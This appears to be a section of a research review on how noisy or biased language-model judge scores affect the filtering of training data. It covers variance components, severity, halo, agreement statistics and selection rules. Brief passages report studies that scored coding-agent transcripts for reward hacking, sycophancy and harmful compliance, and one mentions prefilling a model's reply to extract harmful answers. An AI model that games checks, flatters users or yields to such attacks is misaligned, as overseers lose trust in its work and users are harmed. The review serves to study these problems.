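A prompt can also make judges look more alike than they are. Pairs of judges gave the same score 79% of the time when the prompt included the correct plan and 93% of the time when it didn't. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher agreement without the plan to the default of 1, which moved all the judges towards the same score.

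Son and colleagues found that the prompt had much less effect on the order of documents. They had the two GPT-OSS judges score the mathematics solutions again with two other prompts, one for grading proofs from 0 to 7 and one for judging only whether the solution was correct. The score levels changed, but the rank correlation between any two prompts was between 0.91 and 0.96.

The two findings are compatible. If a new default lowers the scores of bad plans more than those of good plans, the scores move closer to the reference while the order stays the same. Son and colleagues' setup also favoured a stable order, because they averaged 64 calls per solution, which removes most random error, and scored a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions. Single scores for a set of similar documents would probably correlate less well.

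If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.95 between two prompts means that about one pair of documents in ten changes order. About 17% of the documents in the worst fifth under one prompt would fall outside it under the other. With a fixed cutoff, the change in the overall level of the scores would also affect which side of the cutoff some documents fall on.

### Swapping the judge

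Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, kept the prompt the same and changed the judge. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Five commercial models judged each pair of answers in both orders. Han and Kim then ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with the voters' ranking. They also had the judges repeat 500 of the comparisons, for three runs in all.

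| Judge | Pairs of chatbots in the voters' order, out of 36 | Same verdict in all three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 84.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 80.7% |

A random ranking would put 18 pairs in the voters' order on average, so Luna did only slightly better than chance. Yet it gave the same verdict in all three runs for four fifths of the comparisons. A team that checked only whether Luna repeated its verdicts could have concluded that it was a usable judge.

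Judging more answers would not have solved the problem. Han and Kim tested samples of up to 100 comparisons for each pair of chatbots. Among the 23 pairs where voters clearly preferred one chatbot, Luna's verdicts failed to converge on that chatbot for 16 pairs, and Haiku's failed to do so for one.

Luna's result may be a poor measure of the model itself, because it ran with reasoning switched off. The test was also small, with only nine chatbots, and the votes record what people liked, which may differ from what was correct. Han and Kim suggest that the larger models, Opus and Sonnet, may have matched the voters less well than Haiku because they gave more weight to correctness than to presentation, but they did not test this. Whatever the reason, a team can't assume that a larger model will be better at judging the team's own criterion.

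Some differences between the judges depended on which company made the chatbot. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's chatbots 0.25 higher on average than the voters did. Haiku, itself an Anthropic model, scored them 0.10 lower than the voters did. Replacing Luna with Haiku would therefore raise some chatbots' scores and lower others', and no single adjustment to the scores would make the two judges match.

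When a team has no human votes, it can check one judge's conclusions against another's. Han and Kim tried this on the 23 pairs of chatbots for which the votes gave a statistically clear winner. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. When they kept only the conclusions that Haiku's matched, eight remained, of which seven were right. The check removed six of Luna's seven mistakes but left 15 pairs with no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 pairs and wrong on the same one, so checking one against the other removed no mistakes.

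The judge can also change without anyone intending it. Part of the software behind Keough's main collection of 8,830 scored replies would switch permanently to an older Gemini model, with reasoning off, if the account ran out of quota. The software didn't record which judge gave each score, so Keough could only check for a switch indirectly. Keough found no sudden change in how often repeated votes matched, but calls this weak evidence that one judge scored everything.

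How much the choice of judge matters also depends on the criterion. On the scale from 0 to 5, the reliability of the six models in Li and colleagues' study was 0.96 for both toxic statements and moral choices, but only 0.57 for summaries. The human raters reached 0.93 on the same summaries, so it is possible to score them consistently. The models' figures appear to be for the average of all six models' scores. If so, a single model's reliability would be about 0.81 for toxic statements and 0.18 for summaries. A team could reasonably worry less about which judge it uses for toxicity than for something like clarity.

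### Splitting the variance into parts

Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates these effects in one calculation. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) applies its terms to the evaluation of AI systems. Each choice in the set-up, such as the judge, the rubric or the language of the prompt, is called a facet. The method estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from the documents, from each facet, and from combinations of the two.

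Take two judges and three documents, with these invented expected scores on the safety scale:

| Document | Judge A | Judge B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A recipe | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The neighbourhood answer | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| A joke about the end of the world | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Judge A's scores are one point higher than Judge B's on average. This is a difference in severity, which also occurs among human examiners. But the difference is two points for the joke and half a point for the other documents. The variation left after subtracting the average difference is the judge-by-document interaction. A difference in severity alone would not change the ranking. Because of the interaction, Judge A ranks the joke as the least safe document, while Judge B ranks the neighbourhood answer lowest for safety.

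Adding the random error between repeated calls gives four parts:

variance of a score = V(document) + V(judge) + V(judge × document) + V(repeat)

To estimate all four parts, every judge has to score every document at least twice. The differences between repeated calls give the repeat part, and the differences between the judges' overall averages give severity. The interaction is the disagreement between judges on particular documents that remains after allowing for severity and random error. With only one score per judge and document, the interaction and repeat parts cannot be separated. The residual in the ICC is a mixture of the two.

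Once a team has the estimates, it can work out how steady another design would be before paying for it. This step is called a decision study. If J judges each score a document R times and the team averages all the scores, the error variance is

error variance = [V(judge) + V(judge × document)] ÷ J + V(repeat) ÷ (J × R)

More calls shrink only the last term, while more judges shrink both.

The formula treats the judges as a random sample from a larger group of possible judges. Lu and colleagues instead treat their choices of set-up as fixed, so their conclusions cover only the set-ups they tested. Similarly, a team that always uses the same judge may get perfectly consistent scores, but it can't tell whether another judge would agree.

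Lu and colleagues also had three small open models score 2,000 translations from 16 systems, and varied the rubric and the output format. On a standardised measure of how far the results moved, changing the rubric had an effect of 0.067, the judge 0.055 and the format 0.047, so the choice of judge mattered no more than the details of the prompt. The judges' rankings of the 16 systems were also about equally close to the human ranking, a much milder result than Han and Kim's. But random error was almost five times as large for Llama 3.1 8B as for Qwen 2.5 7B, so a single figure for the repeat part can be wrong for any particular judge.

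### What repeating one judge can remove

In Keough's panel, four judges from three companies scored 1,200 chatbot replies for sycophancy, with three votes per judge on each reply under the same rubric. Differences between the replies accounted for 67.2% of the variance in the scores, the judges (severity and interaction together) for 17.7%, and repeated calls to the same judge for 15.1%.

Putting these shares into the formula shows how much of the variance in an averaged score would come from the replies:

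| Design | Calls per reply | Share from the replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge, one call | 1 | 67% |
| One judge, three calls | 3 | 75% |
| One judge, unlimited calls | no limit | 79% |
| Three judges, one call each | 3 | 86% |
| Four judges, three calls each | 12 | 92% |

Calling one judge three times costs about as much as calling three similarly priced judges once each, but it reduces the noise in the scores much less. Even unlimited calls to one judge would leave 21% of the variance in the scores unrelated to the replies.

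Averaging three votes from one judge removes two thirds of the random error, which is about 31% of all the noise. Keough's estimate that a three-vote design with one judge controls about half of the noise is therefore too high for an average. Random error makes up 46% of the noise, and removing all of it would take unlimited calls.

The exact limit for a single judge is uncertain because Keough had to reconstruct one judge's votes from their recorded mean and standard deviation. Without those votes, the judges' share of the noise falls from 54% to 45%, and the limit rises from 79% to 82% if the replies' share stays at 67.2%.

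The limit could also be higher for a team that needs only one judge's ranking, because only the interaction then matters. Keough gives a single figure for severity and interaction combined, but severity was probably not negligible. In a separate comparison of 582 replies, the Gemini judge's scores averaged 0.34 points higher than a DeepSeek model's.

A team that tests only one judge would overestimate how far its scores generalise, because the usual reliability formula also counts differences between documents that appear only in that judge's scores. With the panel's figures, reliability would be between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on how the judges' share of the variance divides between severity and interaction. That range is above the conventional threshold of 0.7, but the share of the variance that the judges have in common is 0.67, just below it.

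The 67.2% also does not measure validity, because it includes any errors that all four judges share. Judges tend to share errors, and adding more judges of the same kind would not remove them.

The judges disagreed mainly on a minority of the replies. For each reply, Keough measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the four judges' average scores. The typical gap was zero, and only 6.2% of replies had a gap of two points or more. But the mean gap was 0.14 points for replies with no or almost no sycophancy, 1.39 for mild cases, 1.66 for moderate ones and 0.63 for severe ones. The rubric probably exaggerated the disagreement on mild and moderate cases, because judges that mostly use 1, 3 and 5 usually differ by at least two points when they disagree on a vote. The 67.2% would probably be lower in a collection with more of these cases, where changing the judge is most likely to change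 the score.

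## Do scores for alignment or clarity measure what they name?

Comparing judges with one another shows how much a score depends on the choice of judge, but not which judge is right. To determine that, researchers need scores from another source, usually human readers. Exam researchers have studied the same problem in human markers for about a century. The errors they describe include severity, in which a marker scores too harshly, and halo, in which one overall impression affects every criterion. In alignment scoring, halo would give a clearly written document a higher alignment score because it is clear.

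### Severity

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for these errors in twelve language models. The main collection was 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which markers on public correction websites had scored on five criteria for a total between 0 and 1,000. The second was 1,400 English essays, each marked by two trained raters working independently. The models scored each essay three times at a temperature of 0.7, though one model's provider withdrew it before the English round. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any scores, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

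On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6), but all twelve judges correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Shifting all of a judge's scores by the same amount doesn't change its correlation, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would have seen almost no difference between two judges whose average scores were a fifth of the scale apart.

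Trained people's average scores differ much less than the judges' do. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the eleven judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will spread more widely than two people, but after allowing for this, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

Severity depends on the task as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Zhu found too lenient on short science answers, was the most severe judge of the English essays, scoring them 31% of the range lower than the trained raters did. Asking for one overall score instead of five also changed how severe some judges were. Rewording the rubric reversed which judge was more severe in only about 3 of 55 pairs in Portuguese, but in about 12 of 55 in English. Temperature had little effect, since setting it to 0 moved no judge's average by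 more than 9 points.

The damage is greatest when a project uses a fixed cutoff. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed with the human markers but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. A constant shift wouldn't affect a project that removes the worst fifth of its documents, but the shift wasn't always constant. On two of the four English sets, all eleven judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth the judges were typically harsher on weak essays. Being harsher on good essays pushes the scores closer together. The expected scores can stay in the same order, but with smaller gaps between them, random error puts more documents in the wrong order.

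Sunkavalli's estimates also split the variance due to the choice of judge into two parts that Keough reported together. In the Portuguese scores, differences in judges' severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular essays or essay topics accounted for 15.3%. Repeated calls accounted for 7.8%. A team that needs only a ranking can ignore severity, but about half of the variance due to the choice of judge remains.

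### New versions of the same judge

Providers replace their models, so a team's judge can change without the team choosing a new one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
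| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes are larger than chance would produce, and they don't all go in the same direction. If a team scored half of its collection with Sonnet 4.5 and half with Sonnet 4.6, the second half would look much worse even if the documents were equally good. The changes could come from the models themselves or from the provider's software, since Sunkavalli reached every judge through one hosted service.

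In four of the five pairs, agreement with the human scores changed along with severity. Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift, which would have made the change hard to notice. Severity is still easier to monitor than agreement. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five severity shifts at least 86% of the time, although the smallest needs about 100 essays.

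### Steady scores that are still wrong

Nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. But their scores were far from the human scores, with a root-mean-square error between 165 and 243 points even after Sunkavalli averaged three calls.

Very little of this is random error. The variance between repeated calls averaged 1,877, which gives a standard deviation of 43 points for one call and 25 for an average of three. Squared errors add, so with typical random error, averaging unlimited calls would reduce an error of 165 points only to √(165² − 25²), or about 163.

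Severity explains much more of the error for some judges than for others. Removing each judge's average shift would cut Sonnet 4.6's error from 243 to 153 points, but Llama 3.3's only from 183 to 181. A team can estimate this shift from a sample of human scores, but removing it still leaves every judge with an error of at least 150 points. Part of the remaining error must come from the human scores, because the websites published only one set of scores per essay and no information about who gave them. The English essays, which have scores from two trained raters, allow a fairer test. The best judge's error was smaller than the typical difference between those raters on only one of the four sets.

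### Halo

Halo is hard to measure because good writers tend to do well on every criterion. Sunkavalli therefore removed the part of each score that the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion could explain. If what remains is still correlated across criteria, the judge may be scoring from a general impression.

When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, these remainders were less correlated for the median judge than for either rater. The median judge's average correlation was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The judges had looked as bad as people or worse when their scores on Portuguese essays were compared with human scores on English ones, but the essays and criteria differed as well as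 the languages. In that comparison, the judges' average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 between judges, while the human raters' was close to 0 on one English set and 0.26 on another.

The human figures rose this much only because the new calculation included the judges. Since the measure can change so much when the marks stay the same, we can't use it to tell whether judges or people show a stronger halo effect, and Sunkavalli leaves the question open.

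When six judges scored 125 essays again with a separate call for each criterion, the median correlation between criteria fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Since the essays were the same, roughly half of the measured halo seems to come from producing all the scores in one reply, as GPT-4 did when it scored fourteen criteria for Peng and colleagues. The rest is harder to remove with separate calls, because the judge still reads the same prose each time.

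Even a modest halo effect can change which documents a project keeps. Suppose each point of clarity adds 0.3 to a judge's alignment score. A document with a target score of 3.0 for alignment and 5 for clarity would then get 4.5, while one with 3.3 for alignment and 3 for clarity would get 4.2, so the less aligned document would rank higher. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because the essay audit did not include alignment. A project could test for this effect directly by rewriting documents to be clearer without changing what they recommend, then checking whether their alignment scores rise.

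### Length and style

Judges may also respond to how familiar a text sounds. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave judges three prompts. The first asked only about quality, the second named the criterion, and the third added a definition and a description of each score. GPT-4 Turbo's correlations with human ratings were 0.41, 0.47 and 0.47, so adding the full rubric barely improved on naming the criterion. The full rubric raised the correlation by about 0.05 for two smaller models but lowered it by 0.03 for another.

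They also tried perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, which involves no criterion. On criteria of textual quality such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.44 for scores from prompted judges. Judges may therefore partly give higher scores to text that resembles their training data, whatever the criterion in the prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because on a set of human conversations the correlation was only 0.19 for perplexity and about 0.42 for the prompted judges. The models are also more than two years old.

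The evidence on length is more reassuring. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, in about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0. When the judges compared two chatbot answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less for every judge. Studies from around 2023 had found much larger effects. But Norman and colleagues used a single prompt for comparisons, and a plain correlation doesn't separate length from quality, so it could hide a preference for length if the longer answers were worse on average. The result is also weak evidence about pointwise scores for long documents.

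Researchers can sometimes demonstrate a systematic error without any human scores by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the score. If the score changes, at least one of the two scores is wrong. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept a response fixed and changed only the race or gender mentioned in the user's prompt, using requests where neither was relevant. The reward model they tested gave the same response a higher reward when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

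### Agreement beyond chance

Most reports on a judge give the percentage of items on which it matches human labels. Like Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a judge and a human reader each label 100 documents as safe or unsafe:

| | Reader: safe | Reader: unsafe | Total |
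| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the reader agree on 90 of 100 documents. Both label 90% of the documents "safe", so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa is a better guide to this judge than raw agreement because the judge missed half of the unsafe documents. A judge that called everything safe would also agree with the reader on 90 documents, but its kappa would be 0. If half the documents were unsafe, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

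Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge, by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on that benchmark, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. Chance can't account for all of this gap. An MT-Bench verdict can be a win for either answer or a tie, and if all three were equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably reflects poor agreement between judges and people on ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about 10 points, close to what the formula for kappa predicts.

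The same study shows that scores can be reliable without being valid. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, but across both orders of each pair it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time. On JudgeBench, where each comparison has an objectively correct verdict, Qwen's kappa was only 0.29. High repeatability is compatible with position bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly, though Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox. Claude Opus 4.6 had a repeatability of 0.958 and almost no position bias, so repeatable judges are not always biased.

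Position bias is a systematic error if a team always shows the answers in the same order, but part of the random error if the team randomizes the order for each call. The kind of error that a rubric's wording causes also depends on the design.

A judge that does well on one criterion may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels show which answer people preferred, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where they show which answer is correct.

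### Agreement on criteria close to alignment

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on behaviours that matter for alignment. One model tried to provoke bad behaviour in a second model working as a coding agent, and three judges scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The criteria were harmful compliance (carrying out harmful instructions hidden among ordinary tasks), reward hacking (making a task's checks pass without doing the work) and sycophancy (endorsing a faulty code change under pressure).

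| Criterion | Alpha, all three judges | Rank correlation, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | Rank correlations with MiniMax M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful compliance | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.65 |
| Reward hacking | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.70 and 0.71 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.72 and 0.73 |

All three alphas are below the conventional threshold of 0.8, but GLM and Kimi ranked the transcripts almost identically, so much of the disagreement comes from MiniMax. No humans scored the transcripts, so the figures can't show whether GLM and Kimi were right or made the same errors.

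The transcripts were also unusually varied, which makes it easier for judges to agree. For reward hacking, the average score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1 across experimental conditions. When the same judges scored how realistic each scenario was, nearly all the scores fell in a narrow band, and alpha was between −0.04 and 0.15.

Demir and colleagues had three judges score chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on criteria such as whether the advice would stay the same if the person's race or gender were different. All three gave the same score on 81% of ratings, yet weighted kappa, which counts each disagreement by the square of its size, averaged only 0.26. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.39 across four combinations of prompts and rubrics. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, and every answer came from one model that the researchers had trained on text with no references to people. With so few poor answers,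 both the low kappa and the 81% agreement are weak evidence about whether the judges would catch serious bias.

A collection of ordinary web documents could resemble either case, depending on how many are clearly bad. A team would need to measure agreement on a sample of its own documents, including enough low-scoring ones to test whether the judge can find them.

### Does alignment have a single target score?

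Comparing a judge with human readers works best when the readers mean the same thing by the criterion. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI collected evidence on how much people disagree about what makes a good answer. They had roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries rate criteria for how a chatbot should answer value-laden questions, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and let them add their own criteria.

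Some of the results conflict. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the average rating was positive both for leaving out moral and religious commentary and for including the Islamic context of the practice, though no answer can fully do both.

Hitzig and colleagues then combined the ratings into a score for each answer and tested it on 982 people, who ranked new answers to 140 of the questions. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time, while the score matched the crowd's average ordering for about 75% of pairs. A gap like this is expected when people disagree, because if 65% of people prefer one answer, no score can match the preferences of more than 65% of them. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that when preferences are split, there may be no single stable target to predict.

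One view is that such disagreement is error, caused by readers misunderstanding the rubric or losing concentration, and that the remedy is to train them, write clearer instructions and average their scores. Essay marking offers some support, since trained raters can end up almost equally severe. But they still disagreed about individual essays, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 between the two raters' scores.

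The other view is that disagreement among readers is information about what people value, and that averaging the scores discards it. One document might get a 3 from every reader, while another gets a 1 from half of them and a 5 from the rest. Both average 3, but a developer might well want to treat them differently.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, leave room for both views. They trace variation in human ratings to three sources: real differences in how people interpret the item, lapses of attention, and the effect of having to choose one option when several seem reasonable. The last can mislead even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that 40% of readers think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 20% think only "not toxic" is, and 40% would accept either. If f is the share of this last group who choose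 "toxic" when they have to pick one, then

share choosing "toxic" = 0.40 + 0.40f

If f is 0.1, 44% choose "toxic" and the majority label is "not toxic". If f is 0.9, 76% choose "toxic" and the majority label becomes "toxic", although nobody's opinion has changed. A judge could therefore match the readers' mixture of views and still look wrong because it resolves unclear cases differently.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every option they find reasonable, then comparing the judge with the whole distribution of ratings instead of one label. In a test with five commercial models and a dataset of online comments, the usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method picked. The test covered only toxicity and used one dataset, but people probably disagree more about alignment than about toxicity.

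Asking the same readers twice would help show which view fits a particular case. If a reader gives the document about moving to a new neighbourhood a 3 one week and a 4 the next, the difference is error. If one reader always gives it a 3 and another always gives it a 4, they may have different ideas of what counts as unsafe. In generalizability theory, the first difference is part of the repeat variance and the second is part of the interaction between reader and document.

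A more detailed rubric can make readers agree without settling which of them was right. The safety prompt that Reddy and colleagues used gives a 4 to the remark about overthrowing a corrupt government. Readers trained on that prompt would probably all give it a 4, but only because whoever wrote the rubric had already made a contestable political choice for them.

The average rating of many careful readers seems a reasonable target for clarity. But a target score for alignment means little until a team says whose ratings it uses and how it combines them. The size of the systematic error depends on those choices. For example, the judge's expected score of 3.6 for the neighbourhood document is 0.6 too high if the chosen readers would give it a 3, and 0.4 too low if they would give it a 4.

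## What do noisy scores do to the choice of training documents?

When a project uses scores to select training documents, an error in a score matters only if it changes whether the document is used for training. How often this happens depends on the selection rule.

### Three selection rules

The simplest rule is a fixed cutoff. In *DKL* (2026), a study of teaching models the contents of books, Llama 3.1 70B rated question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only those rated 10. This removed about 31% of all pairs and about 71% of those that human readers had called ill-formed. The cutoff worked much better than removing pairs at random, but more than a quarter of the ill-formed pairs still passed it, even though it was the strictest possible.

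Projects that filter web text often keep a fixed share of documents instead. They usually score a sample of documents, estimate from it the score that only the top 10% (say) exceed, and keep everything above that score (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*). Unlike a fixed cutoff, this rule is unaffected by a judge's overall severity.

A gentler rule is to sample. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (2024) describes samplers that draw high-scoring documents more often. Suppose a document's chance of selection is proportional to its score X, where X is the target score T plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to T. If the target scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then in a large collection

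mean target score of the sample = mean(T × X) ÷ mean(X) = mean(T²) ÷ mean(T) = μ + σ²/μ

Random errors cancel out because some documents score too high by chance and others too low. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the sample averages 3.33 whether or not the scores are noisy. That is only a small improvement on 3, and most project teams want a larger one.

### Regression to the mean

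Keeping only the top-ranked documents improves the text much more, but random errors no longer cancel out. A document can reach the top because it is good or because random error raised its score, so the selected documents' scores are too high on average.

Suppose there is no systematic error and both the target scores and the random errors follow normal distributions. The best estimate of a document's target score is then

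estimated target score = μ + r(X − μ)

where r is the reliability. It appears here because the slope of the line that best predicts T from X is their covariance divided by the variance of X. The random error is unrelated to T, so the covariance is just the variance of T, and the ratio is the definition of reliability. With a reliability of 0.6, documents that score 2 points above the average are really only 1.2 points above it. If the judge scored them again, their average would fall 40% of the way back to the mean. This is regression to the mean.

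The same formula gives the average quality of a selected group. In a normal distribution, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the reliability r gives the group's true advantage in standard deviations of the observed scores. The standard deviation of target scores is √r times that of observed scores, so the advantage is √r × 1.75 standard deviations of target scores, or 1.36 when the reliability is 0.6.

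| Share kept | Perfect scores | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 30% | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.57 | 1.36 |
| Top 3% | 2.27 | 2.03 | 1.76 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.38 | 2.06 |

So moderately noisy scores still give 77% of the possible improvement in average quality, but they are much less useful for identifying particular documents. At a reliability of 0.6, only about 54% of the documents in the top tenth by score are in the true top tenth.

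Noise does more harm in absolute terms when selection is stricter, and how strict selection should be depends on the size of the training run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained over 500 models on different selections. The best share to keep rose from the top 3% for small runs to a projected 30% for runs with a thousand times as much computation. If the same trend holds for judges' scores, larger projects can select less strictly, and noise would do them less harm.

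Systematic error that varies between documents also reduces the benefit of selection. If reliability is 0.6 and a quarter of the stable variance comes from something irrelevant, such as length, the top 10% of documents by score would average only 1.18 standard deviations above the mean in true quality. Averaging unlimited calls per document would raise this only to 1.52.

Nait Saada and colleagues found a related problem with classifiers trained to tell a small, high-quality reference set from ordinary web text. Stricter selection generally produced models that were better at school science questions. But for most reference sets, models trained on the strictest selections were worse at predicting the reference text than models trained on looser ones, and in some cases worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The classifier favours documents that are unlike ordinary web text, and these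 aren't necessarily typical of the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that its scores mostly measure similarity of style or subject.

### When harmful documents are rare

Filters for harmful text face another problem, which is that most documents are harmless. Suppose 1% of a collection is harmful, and a judge catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For 10,000 documents:

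| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged documents, or about 15%, are harmful. The filter still cuts the harmful share of the kept text from 1% to about 0.1%. In a collection of 600 billion tokens, like the one Maini and colleagues filtered, that would leave about 600 million harmful tokens.

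Published accuracy figures can hide this. *Meta-rater* (2025) reports F1 scores of 87% to 92% for models that rate text on four criteria, including readability and reasoning. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged, so it depends on how common those cases are. The judge in the example would get an F1 of 92% on a test set where half the documents were harmful, but 26% on the collection above.

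Most projects that filter for safety would rather remove too much text than too little. Maini and colleagues gave each document the higher of two safety scores, one from a language model and one from a small classifier, so that a harmful document got through only if both missed it. If each rater had the error rates in the example and their errors were independent, the pair would miss 1% of harmful documents but wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless ones. Taking the higher score also turns random error into systematic error. If the two scores have independent errors of standard deviation σ, the higher score is too high by 0.56σ on average.

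A more careful check can recover some of the lost text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested two filters that removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to 9.36% of the documents for the last stage of training. The second used a classifier to check those documents and kept almost half of them, so it removed only 4.96% of the total. Both filters greatly reduced what the model knew about the subject and had little effect on its general knowledge.

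Rathi and Radford (2026) tested the effect of labelling errors most directly, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to stop models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by removing individual medical tokens from the training text. Their largest model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computation. They also trained a series of smaller models after flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. A small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective, and further increases did less additional damage.

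Rathi and Radford could still make a poor filter effective by removing far more text and training a larger model. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of everything else, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains, although it did perform somewhat worse on them. They expect similar results for text that affects alignment, but haven't tested this. A few leftover pages might be enough to teach a fact, while a general tendency in a model's behaviour could depend more on the overall balance of its training text.

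### Who bears the errors

Harmful text that a filter misses mainly affects the people who later use the model. When the filter wrongly flags text, the model learns less about the people and subjects the text describes, which is a loss for those people.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven older filters on web pages and measured how much text about different groups each one removed. A list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the text mentioning Western women and 2.3% of the text mentioning Western men. A profanity classifier removed 0.89% and 0.21%, respectively. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, removed almost equal shares, 0.13% and 0.11%.

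The paper concludes that filtering affects women most, but the two quality filters it tested removed a larger share of the text about men. The stricter one removed 44.6% of the text about Western men and 33.1% of the text about Western women. Some of the flags on text about women may also have been correct, since women are frequent targets of online abuse. None of the seven filters was a language model following a rubric, so a project would have to repeat the count with its own judge.

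Text that discusses harm to explain or condemn it is especially easy to lose. One document that Maini and colleagues treated as sensitive was a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. They had a model rewrite such text instead of deleting it, and the model turned the caption into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewrite keeps the subject in the training data, but it opens with "a postcard from a long time ago" where the original gave a place and year.

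Removing every mention of a harm can make a model less accurate on harmless questions, even when the labels are perfect. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects, in which the only forbidden text stated which drug would cause a given injury. When they removed exactly that text, the model could still work out the answers from ordinary warnings about side effects, and attackers got harmful answers 31% of the time by starting the model's reply for it. Removing the warnings as well brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. Every label was correct, so this loss came entirely from the choice of what to remove.

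### Ties at the cutoff

When Reddy and colleagues removed the worst 20% of their examples by safety score, they randomly broke ties at the cutoff. Their removal rates suggest that most of the removed examples were picked at random from the tied ones.

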